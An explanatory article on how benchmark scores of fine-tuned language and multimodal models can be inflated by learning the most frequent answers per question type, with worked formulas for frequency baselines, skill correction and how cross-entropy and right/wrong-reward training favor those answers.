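# Learning the frequent answers: how fine-tuned language models can score well on a benchmark without solving it

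## Benchmarks, fine-tuning and learned shortcuts

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure and compare what AI models can do. On many benchmarks, the same few answers are correct so often that a model can score points just by giving them. VSI-Bench, for instance, tests how well models understand indoor spaces from video. A typical counting question is "How many cabinet(s) are in this room?", and Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found that "2" is the correct answer to over half of the counting questions. A program that always answers "2" would therefore get most of these questions right without using the video.

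That program clearly cannot count. It is harder to tell whether a large language model can count when its developers have trained it on thousands of similar questions. The model may have learned to count objects, or that "2" is usually right, or some of both, and we cannot tell which from the score alone.

Benchmark scores matter in both research and business. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks as the dominant method for evaluating machine learning models, with researchers justifying a new technique largely by showing that it beats the best earlier result. Moritz Hardt, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, writes that technology executives now recite benchmark numbers to their shareholders.

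### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

An item in a question-answering benchmark usually has a question, a correct answer and the evidence the question is about, such as a photograph, a video, a scan of a room or a passage of text. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known early example with pictures, the VQA ("visual question answering") benchmark, which has about 205,000 photographs and 614,000 questions. Crowd workers wrote questions meant to stump an imaginary "smart robot", such as "How many slices of pizza are there?", and ten other workers answered each one.

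The usual score is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right has an accuracy of 70%. Someone still has to decide what counts as correct, and people do not always agree on whether a wall is "white" or "off-white". The VQA designers therefore gave partial credit. If n of the ten workers gave the same answer as the model, the model earns

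score = min(n/3, 1)

so that agreement with three people is worth a full point and agreement with one is worth a third. (Published scores then average this over every group of nine among the ten workers.)

Exact matching works poorly for numerical questions because it scores guesses of 19 and 3 the same when the answer is 20, though 19 is much closer. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced VSI-Bench, instead uses a score called mean relative accuracy for these questions. It compares the relative error, |guess − truth| / truth, with ten tolerances from 50% down to 5% in steps of five points, and the score is the share of tolerances that the error is under. If a room has three chairs and the model answers "2", the error is one third, which is under four of the tolerances (50%, 45%, 40% and 35%), so the answer scores 0.4. A model that always gives the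 same number can therefore earn partial credit even when that number is wrong.

None of these rules takes any account of how the model arrived at its answer.

### Training, validation and test splits

Hardt reduces the method to splitting the data into a training set and a test set, allowing anything on the training set, and ranking models on the test set. Most projects also need a third portion, the validation set. The University of Edinburgh's course notes, *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, explain why. Developers fit a model on the training set, but they also try many variants of it and keep the best. The winner is partly lucky, so its score on the questions used to select it is too high. Developers should make those choices on the validation set and use the test set only for the final report.

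The VQA designers divided their test questions into four parts. They never published results on one part, the "test-reserve" set, and treated a large difference between a method's public score and its reserve score as a warning sign. This guards against overfitting to particular test questions, whether by a model or its developer. It doesn't guard against a model that has learned which answers are common, because the same answers are common in the reserve set.

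A question type is a group of questions that ask for the same kind of thing, such as "How many ...?" or "What color is ...?" Agrawal and colleagues grouped their questions by opening words. The answer prior, written P(answer | question type), is how often each answer is correct within a question type, before considering the evidence for a particular question.

A random split gives the training and test sets almost the same distribution of answers. If a designer has 10,000 counting questions, half with the answer "2", and draws 2,000 at random for the test set, on average 1,000 of those will have the answer "2". The standard deviation is about 20 questions, or one percentage point, so in roughly 95% of draws the share of "2" in the test set falls between 48% and 52%. The share in the 8,000 training questions varies even less. A model that learns how often "2" is the answer in the training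 set will therefore find almost the same frequency in the test set.

Random splitting is popular because it makes the test score an unbiased estimate of how the model would do on new questions from the same distribution, meaning the same source with the same frequencies. According to the Edinburgh notes, the estimate applies only to that distribution, and future data usually come from a different one.

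Many recent benchmarks have no training set. VSI-Bench, for example, was released with only test questions. But its designers generated most of them by filling templates with facts from existing scans of rooms, and anyone can apply the same templates to other rooms. Brown and colleagues did this to produce 10,000 training questions. The rooms are new and no test question appears in the training data, so this is not contamination (training on the test items themselves). However, both sets use the same templates, so regularities that the templates create in the test questions also appear in the training questions.

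### Fine-tuning, zero-shot and few-shot testing

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on examples of a particular task. In the cases discussed here, the examples are usually a benchmark's own training questions, each paired with its correct answer. The model produces a probability for each possible answer, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct answer a little more probable next time.

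In a zero-shot test, the model hasn't been fine-tuned for the benchmark and receives only the question, the evidence and perhaps an instruction about format. Yang and colleagues tested all their models on VSI-Bench this way. In few-shot testing, the prompt also includes a handful of solved examples, but the model's parameters don't change. These examples can hint at the form of the expected answers and perhaps at which ones are common, but they provide much less statistical information than thousands of training questions.

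A model tested "zero-shot" may still have seen the task in training, because modern models train on huge collections of web pages and the people evaluating them generally do not know what those pages contained. Hardt compares the result to an exam in which a worse student has crammed better. His remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before comparing them, so that all are equally prepared. This may well make the ranking fairer, which is a good reason to fine-tune. But it also gives every model the same opportunity to learn the answer prior, meaning how frequent each answer is, and that makes the scores themselves harder to interpret as measures of skill.

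### Multimodal models as a laboratory

A multimodal language model accepts input besides text, such as images, video or 3D scans. In a common design, a separate network called an encoder converts an image into lists of numbers, which the language model processes alongside the words of the question. A video goes in as a series of still frames. The language model can still process text on its own, so it can produce a plausible answer from the question alone.

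That makes these models convenient for studying shortcuts. With a benchmark of images, videos or 3D scenes, a researcher can withhold the visual input and keep the whole question. A model asked "How many chairs are in this room?" without seeing the room can only guess. Researchers call such a model blind. Comparing a model's scores with and without the visual input gives an idea of how much that input contributed. Reading-comprehension benchmarks allow a similar test, because a researcher can remove the passage and keep the question. The test doesn't work for arithmetic problems, where the question itself contains all the evidence.

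The VQA designers had instructed their question writers to ask only questions that required the image, so a blind model that does well must be using something other than the intended skill. There are at least two possible explanations, which Brown and colleagues distinguish. A knowledge-based shortcut uses what the model learned in pretraining. For example, a model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" without the image because most refrigerators are of similar height and the web is full of their dimensions. A statistical shortcut uses regularities in the benchmark's own questions and answers, such as how often the answer is "2". The two can overlap, since a benchmark about kitchens will also contain many refrigerators of ordinary height. The distinction still matters for fine-tuning, because a model already has general knowledge before it is fine-tuned but has to learn a particular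 benchmark's regularities from somewhere.

### Shortcut learning

The idea of shortcut learning is older than today's multimodal models. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) grouped many separate failures of neural networks under that name. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on the usual tests but fails under harder ones, such as real-world use. For example, a network that classifies photographs of cows may be responding to the grass, so it fails when the cow is on a beach.

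In their toy example, a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three give the right answer on test pictures from the same source, so those pictures cannot show which rule the network learned. Only a test from a different distribution can, such as one with stars where the moons used to be. A standard network trained on these pictures learned to go by position.

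Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a model could learn into nested sets. Only some of all possible rules fit the training data, and only some of those also work on new data from the same distribution. This smaller set includes both shortcuts and the intended solution. Only the intended solution still works when the distribution changes in the relevant way.

The word "shortcut" can misleadingly suggest cheating. The designers intended shape to be the property that counts, but nothing in the training pictures indicates this. The same thing happens with animals. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story, based on a personal communication about the early 1990s, of rats that seemed to discriminate colors in a maze but were actually smelling the paint. From such cases they conclude that machine learning researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately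 explain its performance. They add that networks can acquire high-level abilities, but a good score on a dataset is not sufficient evidence of one.

*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal evaluation, repeats this account and notes that shortcut learning in multimodal models often means relying on patterns in language instead of on the image.

### The answer-prior shortcut

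A model takes an answer-prior shortcut when it answers from the answer prior instead of from the evidence. This is one of many shortcuts. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) examined several others for text-only tasks: taking the answer from the first sentence of a passage, taking it from the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question, or choosing a multiple-choice option because it contains a word that tends to appear in correct options. They call questions on which such a rule fails "anti-shortcut examples". For the rule "always say 2", these are all the counting questions whose correct answer is not 2.

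The answer-prior shortcut requires less information than other shortcuts. Finding the first sentence of a passage requires the passage, but the simplest answer-prior shortcut is just a table that lists one answer for each question type. Benchmark designers sometimes compute the score of this table, called the frequency baseline here, as a floor for judging real models.

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that a benchmark can contain equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers and still be easy to exploit. If the answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" is nearly always "yes", and the answer to questions beginning "Is the man standing" is mostly "no", the overall balance hides two strong priors. Part of the skew comes from the world, and part from the way people collect questions. The VQA workers wrote their questions while looking at a photograph,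 so they tended to ask about a clock tower only when there was one in the picture.

Using a prior can be reasonable. A person who glimpses a dim room and guesses that it has two bedside lamps is reasoning well, and a model that combines such expectations with what is in the video will make fewer mistakes than one that ignores them. It becomes a problem when the model uses the prior instead of the evidence and people report its score as a measure of seeing or counting.

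One claim in the research on this problem is that fine-tuned scores can overstate skill. Goyal and colleagues warned in 2016 that models exploiting language priors can give a false impression of progress in understanding images, and Brown and colleagues make much the same criticism of current multimodal benchmarks. How much a score overstates skill has to be measured for each benchmark and each model. If fine-tuning raised scores only when the model was given the evidence, there would be little reason to worry.

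The other claim is that designers can prevent this by building a benchmark on which giving frequent answers scores poorly, or by searching it for exploitable patterns before release. Brown and colleagues want such a search to be a standard part of benchmark design. The main doubt is whether these fixes work, since removing one pattern from the questions may leave others or create new ones.

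## How many points the frequent answers are worth

The frequency baseline, the score of always giving the most frequent answer for the question type, is easy to calculate from the answer prior. If p(t) is the share of questions that belong to type t, and p(a | t) is the share of those questions to which a is the correct answer, the baseline is

b = Σₜ p(t) × maxₐ p(a | t)

The score from giving the most frequent answers is the sum of the top answer's share within each type, weighted by how common the type is.

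The designers of the first VQA dataset computed this baseline in 2015. Agrawal and colleagues found that answering "yes" to every question scored 29.7%, and that giving the most popular answer for each question type scored 37.5%. Their best model, which had the images, scored 57.8%. Its lead was very uneven, however. On questions with numerical answers the popular answers scored 35.8% and the model 36.8%, so the images seem to have added almost nothing there. Goyal and colleagues later reported that "2" was correct for 39% of the questions beginning "How many", and "tennis" for 41% of those beginning "What sport is". (Agrawal and colleagues give 26% for "2", but as a share of all numerical answers.)

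The baseline also depends on the scoring rule. "Yes" made up 58.8% of the answers to yes/no questions, but always answering "yes" scored 70.8% on them. An answer earns a full point if at least three of the ten workers gave it, so "yes" can earn a full point even when the other seven said "no".

### A worked example

The table describes an invented benchmark with three question types. A model can solve 20% of the questions of each type and guesses on the rest. The last two columns give its score if it guesses the most frequent answer and if it picks at random among the possible answers.

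| Question type | Share of questions | Share of top answer | Possible answers | Score, guessing by frequency | Score, guessing at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 40% | 55% | 10 | 64% | 28% |
| Yes/no | 40% | 60% | 2 | 68% | 60% |
| Colors | 20% | 30% | 10 | 44% | 28% |
| All | 100% | 52% | | 61.6% | 40.8% |

The frequency baseline is b = 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.52. The model solves 20% of the questions and guesses correctly on 52% of the rest, so it scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.52 = 0.616.

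Random guessing is right less often, with probability u = 0.4 × 1/10 + 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/10 = 0.26. If the same model guessed randomly, it would score 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.26 = 0.408. Knowing the frequencies is therefore worth 20.8 points, even though the model's ability to solve the problems is unchanged.

The bonus is (1 − s)(b − u) for a model that solves a share s of the questions. A model that can solve nothing gains 26 points, and one that can solve 90% gains 2.6. Because weak models gain most, frequency guessing shrinks the differences between models' scores. A model that solves 60% of this benchmark would score 80.8%, so a true difference of 40 points from the first model becomes a difference of 19.2 points in score.

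### Recovering the skill

If accuracy is A = s + (1 − s)b, then rearranging gives

s = (A − b) / (1 − b)

For the model above, (0.616 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.20, which is the right answer.

Researchers already use a formula of this form, but usually with a different baseline. *SITE* (2025), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, has multiple-choice questions with varying numbers of options, so a random guess is more likely to be right on some than on others. Its "chance-adjusted accuracy" subtracts the score of random guessing. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to the multiple-choice questions of eight benchmarks. This removes u but not what a model gains from knowing the frequencies. For the invented model, the correction gives (0.616 − 0.26) / 0.74, or 48%, which is more than twice the true skill.

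The choice of baseline can greatly change a model's measured skill. VSI-Bench has questions about relative direction, such as whether the microwave is to your left or right if you stand by the sofa and face the suitcase. They have two, three or four options, so random guessing should get roughly 35%. According to *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), the frequency baseline is 47.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 48.7%. GPT-5's skill is therefore about 21% after correcting for random guessing, but less than 2% after correcting for answer frequencies.

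Neither number can be taken as the true one, because the formula assumes that a model which can't solve a question always gives the most frequent answer. That may be true of a model fine-tuned on thousands of such questions, but a model that has not been trained on the benchmark may not have learned which answer is most frequent. The random guesser in the worked example has a real skill of 20%, but the formula with b = 0.52 gives −23%. A model might also pick answers in proportion to their frequency, answering "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. It would then get 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of yes/no guesses right instead of 60%.

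The formula also assumes that the questions a model can solve are as likely as the others to have the frequent answer. If the 20% that it solves all have the frequent answer, it would have got them right by guessing anyway, so its accuracy is 52% and the formula gives a skill of zero. If they all have rarer answers, its accuracy is 72% and the formula gives 42%. Real models probably fall between these two cases. Small counts may be both the easiest answers to get right and the most common, in which case the formula would understate skill.

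Dividing by (1 − b) also magnifies every difference between models, as Cai and colleagues note for their version. This includes differences due to chance, so with b = 0.52 the random error in a score roughly doubles.

### Priors that depend on the object

So far the guesser has known only the question type. But the question usually names something too, and that name can narrow down the answer considerably. In a test of birthplaces, for example, an Italian-sounding name makes "Rome" a better guess. We can account for this by replacing p(a | t) with p(a | t, o), where o is the object or name in the question, and guessing the most probable answer for each combination of t and o.

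On VSI-Bench's object-size questions, which ask for the longest dimension of an object in centimeters, always giving one common size scores 29.9 points out of 100. Brown and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical model, on the object's category and the sizes of such objects in other questions, and it scored 61.4 without any video. Dishwashers in the benchmark average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so the video adds little once the category is known. The category helps much less with ceiling lights, which average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm.

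Some questions in CV-Bench, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images, ask which of two objects is closer. Brown and colleagues counted 64 such questions that involved books, and the books were closer in 60 of them. A bookcase appeared in 42 questions and was never the closer object. A model that has learned to pick the books and never the bookcase will get nearly all of these right. Bookcases tend to stand against walls, so the pattern may partly reflect how rooms are arranged, but a model that relies on it isn't judging depth in the picture.

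A frequent answer can also score well on questions that start with the same words. Goyal and colleagues found that answering "yes" to every VQA question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%.

A finer prior can never lower the baseline when the prior and the baseline are computed on the same questions, since the guesser can ignore the extra detail. But it can raise the baseline misleadingly. If every object appeared in only one question, the most frequent answer for each object would always be correct and the baseline would be 100%. Brown and colleagues avoided this by computing the frequencies on some questions and scoring the guesses on others.

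A low score for the frequency baseline is therefore only weak evidence that models can't exploit patterns in a benchmark's answers. On VSI-Bench's four-option questions about the order in which objects appear in a video, the baseline scores 25.2%, almost exactly the 25% expected from random guessing. Brown and colleagues found that particular objects tend to occupy particular positions in the correct order, which doesn't show up in a count of correct option letters.

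### When close answers earn credit

With all-or-nothing scoring, the best constant guess is the most frequent answer. That need not be so when a near miss earns something.

Suppose that 40% of the rooms in a benchmark measure 10 square meters, 30% measure 20 and 30% measure 22, and that the score is mean relative accuracy, which VSI-Bench uses for numerical answers. Guessing 10, the most frequent size, scores 0.40, because it earns full credit on the small rooms and nothing on the others, where the error is 50% or more. Guessing 20 earns nothing on the small rooms, full credit on the rooms of 20, and 0.9 on the rooms of 22, where the error of 9.1% is within nine of the measure's ten tolerances. The score is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.57. Guessing 20.95 scores 0.60, because it is within 5% of both 20 and 22 and so earns full credit on all the larger rooms, even though no room has that size.

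Statisticians have studied this problem in forecasting. Gneiting (2009) explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that the best single guess is the mean if the penalty is the squared error, and the median if it is the absolute error. If the penalty is the error as a fraction of the true value, the best guess is a median that gives extra weight to small values. In his simulation of a volatile asset price, one forecaster knew exactly how the computer generated the data and predicted the true expected value each day, while another always predicted 0.05. The constant forecast had a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) and about one-eighteenth of the average percentage error. Gneiting concludes that forecasters need to know the scoring rule in advance, or be told whether to report a mean, a median or something else.

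Mean relative accuracy also divides the error by the true value, which favors low guesses over high ones. A guess of 2 earns 0.4 when the answer is 3, but a guess of 3 earns nothing when the answer is 2. *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (2026) accounts for these effects by using the share of the most frequent answer as the baseline for tasks scored by accuracy, and the score of the best constant guess for tasks scored by mean relative accuracy. Yang and colleagues based VSI-Bench's baseline on the most frequent answer for every task, so it may underestimate what a constant guess can score on the numerical tasks.

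Their baselines vary widely by task:

| VSI-Bench task | Frequency baseline |
|---|---|
| Object counting | 62.1 |
| Relative direction | 47.9 |
| Room size | 33.1 |
| Absolute distance | 32.0 |
| Object size | 29.9 |
| Route planning | 28.4 |
| Appearance order | 25.2 |
| Relative distance | 25.1 |

These eight figures average 35.5, although the published overall figure is 34.0. Counting scores far above the rest because the answer "2" is correct more than half the time and earns partial credit when the true count is 3. Room sizes are harder to exploit because no single guess is close to most of them. Brown and colleagues describe the sizes as roughly log-normal, with many modest rooms and a few very large ones.

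Several strong models scored below the counting baseline in 2025. That baseline is the 62 points a model can earn by giving the same answer every time. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* gives 53.3 for GPT-5 and 46.0 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 94.3 for people. GPT-5 may still have some ability to count, since a model can earn 53 points by counting correctly about half the time. Qwen3-VL-2B, a much smaller model, scored 62.2, which is almost exactly the baseline, so nobody could tell from its score whether it had counted anything.

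### What the answer prior is not

A model can get questions right without the evidence for other reasons, and each calls for a different check.

Knowing the frequent answers is most similar to world knowledge, such as knowing the usual height of a refrigerator. But world knowledge carries over from one benchmark to another, whereas knowing that "2" is the usual count helps only on questions from a similar source. Agrawal and colleagues asked people to answer VQA questions without seeing the image, which gives a rough idea of the difference. On numerical questions, people scored 25.8%, ten points below the table of popular answers. On questions with neither a yes/no nor a numerical answer, they scored 21.2%, compared with 9.4% for the table. People can use common sense to guess the color of a fire hydrant, but not to work out how often the answer to a counting question is "2".

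Answers learned from the benchmark are hard to separate from common-sense knowledge when the guess depends on the object. Dishwashers, for example, are about 90 cm tall both in real kitchens and in VSI-Bench. Yang and colleagues found that models without the video already did much better than the frequency baseline on object size, and they attribute this to common-sense knowledge from pretraining. Where the model learned the number makes little difference to a designer who wants to test vision. *ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of VSI-Bench, includes fewer objects of typical size, which makes both kinds of guess less useful.

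Memorizing test items is easier to distinguish from relying on the answer prior. A model that has seen a question and its answer can repeat the answer even if it is unusual, such as seven chairs, but a model that relies on the prior will get that question wrong. If the test instead uses new questions from the same templates, memorized answers don't help with a new room, while the prior works as well as before.

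A model may also have a habit of choosing a certain option letter, which earns extra points only if that letter is correct unusually often. Yang and colleagues spread the correct letters as evenly as they could, so always choosing "A" on a four-option question scores about 25%. The same is true of a habit of answering with a certain number. Without the video, a model called LongVILA-8B scored 47.5 on counting, which Yang and colleagues attributed to its tendency to answer "2". They hadn't fine-tuned it on the benchmark, but its habit happened to match the benchmark's most common answer.

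To check for a preference for letters, researchers can ask each question several times and rotate the options. Cai and colleagues describe a strict version in which a model gets credit only if it is right every time, so a model that always chooses "A" scores zero. On MMSI, a benchmark of spatial questions about several images, GPT-5-nano scored 31.3% under ordinary testing and 9.8% under the strict rule. They read such drops as a sign that lucky guesses contributed to the ordinary score. Rotation does nothing about the books and the bookcase, however, because the model can follow the word "books" to whichever letter it moves to. (Other features of the options can give the answer away as well, even to a model that hasn't seen the question.)

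### When using a base rate is part of the task

Doctors routinely use answer priors, and they are right to. Suppose that 1% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and that a test detects 90% of cases but also comes back positive for 9% of healthy people. Of 10,000 patients, 100 are ill and 90 of them test positive, as do 891 of the 9,900 healthy patients. A patient with a positive result therefore has a 90 in 981 chance of being ill, or about 9%. A doctor is using the prevalence correctly when they tell this patient "you probably don't have it, but let's run another test." Ignoring the prevalence would frighten many healthy people.

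A second doctor might tell every patient that they are healthy without reading any results. This doctor would be right 99% of the time but miss every case of the disease. After one positive test, both doctors would say that the patient is probably healthy, so that answer cannot distinguish them. If a second, independent test of the same kind is also positive, the first doctor's estimate of the chance of disease rises to about 50%, while the second doctor still says "healthy".

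A model that would answer "2" whatever the video showed is taking the shortcut. Many models probably take it partly, giving the evidence some weight but less than they should.

Whether the points count as deserved also depends on what the score is for. A hospital that wants as few wrong diagnoses as possible among its own patients should test doctors on a realistic mix of cases and let them take into account how common each disease is. But a set of X-rays that are 99% healthy would be a poor test of whether a doctor can read an X-ray. Similarly, a household robot should use whatever it knows about homes, but Yang and colleagues built VSI-Bench to measure how well models understand a space from video, so points earned by ignoring the video are a defect in the measurement.

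Even when it is appropriate to use a base rate, it has to match the cases at hand. If the first doctor moves to a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, a single positive test means an 81% chance of illness, and keeping the old prevalence would be a serious mistake. The counting prior in VSI-Bench has this problem because it partly reflects how the designers chose the questions. They left out every object that appears only once in a room, which makes "2" the smallest possible answer as well as the most common. In an ordinary home, where there is usually one refrigerator and one oven, a model that had learned to say "2" would often be wrong.

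## How training on a benchmark teaches its frequent answers

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model the benchmark's answer prior, which is how often each answer occurs, even if nobody designed the benchmark to do so. This happens because matching those frequencies lowers the training loss.

### What the training loss rewards

The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For each training question, the model divides a total probability of 1 among the possible answers, and the loss is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 when q is 1 and about 2.30 when q is 0.1.

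A model that uses only the question type t gives the same probabilities, q(a | t), to every question of that type. Its average loss is then

L = −Σₐ p(a | t) log q(a | t) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

where p(a | t) is the answer prior. H(p) is the entropy of the answers, which reflects how varied they are, and the model can't change it. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model outputs the answer prior itself.

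Suppose a counting question has ten possible answers, and "2" is correct 55% of the time and each of the others 5%. A model that gives all ten the same probability has an average cross-entropy loss of 2.30, and one that matches the frequencies has a loss of 1.68. A model that puts 99% on "2" and splits the rest evenly has a loss of 3.07, which is worse than the uniform model's, because the loss is very high whenever another answer is correct. Training with this loss therefore pushes a blind model to give "2" a probability near 55% rather than near 100%.

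Training reduces the loss in small steps. The model computes a score for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax. The gradient on a score is the rate at which the loss rises with it, and training moves the score the opposite way. For a single question, the gradient is q(a | t) − 1 if answer a is correct and q(a | t) if it is not. The average over all questions of the type is therefore

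q(a | t) − p(a | t)

If the model starts with equal probabilities, the average gradient is 0.10 − 0.55 = −0.45 for "2" and 0.10 − 0.05 = +0.05 for every other answer. Training raises the score of "2" and lowers the other scores until the model's probabilities match the answer frequencies, at which point the average gradient is zero.

The average gradient is also zero for a model that counts perfectly, since it too answers "2" on 55% of the questions. Its loss is 0 instead of 1.68, so the loss function favors counting. If a fine-tuned model still relies on the prior, it is probably because the prior is quicker and easier to learn.

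### Why models tend to learn the prior early

At the start of training, in a batch of 100 counting questions, 55 push the score of "2" up by 0.9 each and the other 45 push it down by 0.1 each, for a net push of 45. These pushes all act on the same score whatever the video shows, so training can raise it by adjusting a few parameters that react to the words "How many". Learning to recognize three chairs is harder. Only about five of the 100 questions have the answer "3", and they show different rooms from different angles, so the parameter changes they produce partly cancel out. Learning the prior also weakens later training signals, because once the model gives "2" a probability of 55%, a video with two chairs pushes that score up only half as hard as before.

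This argument makes early learning of the prior plausible but doesn't prove it. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, tested this on small networks trained from scratch. The "optimal constant solution" is the best output a network can give while ignoring its input. For the squared-error loss they mostly used, this is the average of the correct outputs, and for cross-entropy it is the answer prior. They proved that a simple kind of network moves toward this solution first if it has bias terms, which are adjustable constants that don't depend on the input. Image classifiers did the same on handwritten digits and photographs. People who spent three days learning which plants went with which planets also chose the most widely shared plants too often at first.

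In one control, they removed the bias terms from an image classifier, and it still learned the constant solution first. They then placed each kind of digit in its own region of a larger image, so that different kinds shared no pixels, and this early phase disappeared. The effect therefore seems to depend on inputs that resemble one another, as benchmark questions written from one template do.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) provide closer evidence from a language model in *How do language models learn facts?* They trained a small model on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthplace, university, employer and three other facts. The model very quickly learned how common each birthplace or university was overall. Its loss then plateaued at the entropy of the answers, H(p) in the formula above, which is the lowest possible loss for a model that knows nothing about any individual.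 It learned who was born where only after this plateau, whose length was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

Early in training, the model drew mostly on the words that indicate the type of fact and little on the person's name. Zucchet and colleagues trained new models using attention patterns (which earlier words the model draws on) from various stages of the first run. Models given patterns from this early stage learned less well than models given those of an untrained network. Relying on the type of fact therefore delayed learning the individual facts, although the model eventually learned them. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) also found that answers to questions from the same template were more concentrated during the plateau than at the end of training.

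*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports a similar order in next-word prediction, where language models first match the frequencies of single words and word pairs and then learn more complex patterns. Researchers disagree about why. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying models during training as well as afterwards, suggests that networks may favor frequent patterns, and that simple patterns may just happen to be frequent. An answer prior is both simple and frequent, so a model should learn it early whether networks favor simplicity or frequency. Deliberately varying the training data would be a stronger test, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers rarely do this at a realistic scale because of the cost.

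Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has skills, which can change the order in which the model comes to rely on different shortcuts and skills. Shinoda and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models on multiple-choice questions that could be answered with either of two shortcuts, picking the option that contained a telltale word or picking the one that shared the most words with the passage and question. The models favored shared words at first and the telltale word by the end. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may already be able to compare words, whereas they need hundreds of training steps to learn a link between a word and the correct answer. That link resembles an answer prior, since both are regularities of one dataset. A multimodal model that can already count a little may likewise use that ability before it has learned how often "2" is correct.

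### From 55% of the labels to 100% of the outputs

A blind model that has learned the prior exactly gives "2" a probability of 55% on every question. But benchmarks usually score a single answer, and evaluators often have the model give its most probable one. The model then answers "2" every time, so an answer that makes up 55% of the labels makes up 100% of the outputs. The same would happen with a share of 30% if every other answer were rarer.

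Always choosing the most frequent answer also scores higher than sampling answers in proportion to their frequency. On these questions, always answering "2" would be right 55% of the time, while sampling would be right only 0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 32.5% of the time.

A model that makes some use of the evidence can also give the most frequent answer too often. Suppose a blurry video, taken alone, favors "3" over "2" by 4 to 1. The prior favors "2" by 55 to 5, or 11 to 1, so the combined odds still favor "2" by 11 to 4. The model would switch to "3" only if the video favored it by more than 11 to 1. An excess of "2"s is therefore a sign that the prior is influencing the answers, but it doesn't show that the model has ignored the video.

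### Training with a right/wrong reward

Many developers now also train models by reinforcement learning. The model tries out answers, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward of a model that uses only the question type is

R = Σₐ p(a | t) q(a | t)

This is a weighted average of the answer frequencies, so it can't exceed the largest of them. It reaches that maximum, 0.55 in the example, only when the model always answers "2". A model that matches the frequencies scores 0.325. Training with right/wrong rewards therefore favors always giving the most frequent answer, before anyone chooses how to pick answers at test time.

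Raising the score of answer a increases R at the rate q(a | t) × (p(a | t) − R). When the probabilities match the frequencies, cross-entropy training has nothing more to gain from the prior. But the rate for "2" is still 0.55 × (0.55 − 0.325) = 0.12, so reinforcement learning continues to raise the score of "2".

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which can weaken or redirect the push toward frequent answers. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best probabilities are proportional to q₀(a) × exp(p(a | t)/β), where q₀ is the starting model. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the model would answer "2" about 94% of the time. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that when many behaviors earn equal reward, the penalty makes training favor the one closest to the starting model.

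The other complication is that the model has to produce an answer before training can reward it, which is why q(a | t) appears in the rate. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) showed this in a toy problem with three correct outputs, where nearly all the probability ended up on the one that was most likely at the start. Training would therefore be slow to reinforce "2" in a model that hardly ever gives that answer.

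No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to test the prediction directly. A direct test would train a model with a right/wrong reward but no evidence, on answers of known frequency, and then check whether it settles on the most frequent one. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Same Reward, Different Skills*. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on geometry problems and tested it on new ones. Training with the diagrams raised its accuracy by 23.8 points, from 17.5%. Training without them raised it by 13.7 points when the model had the diagrams during the test, but by only 4.4 points when it didn't.

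Frequent answers can't explain most of that improvement, because knowing them would have helped just as much without the diagrams. Geometry answers are probably too varied for guessing to help much. Part of the gain came from reading values off marked points in a plot, which improved by about 14 points whether the model had trained on real diagrams or on blank gray images. Ye and colleagues also built coordinate puzzles, of which an untrained model answered only 0.3% correctly without the image. On new puzzles of this kind, 30 steps of training with images raised a larger model's accuracy from 42.5% to 74.0%, while training on gray images produced essentially no gain. That fits the theory, since a model without the image can't learn from rewards it almost never receives.

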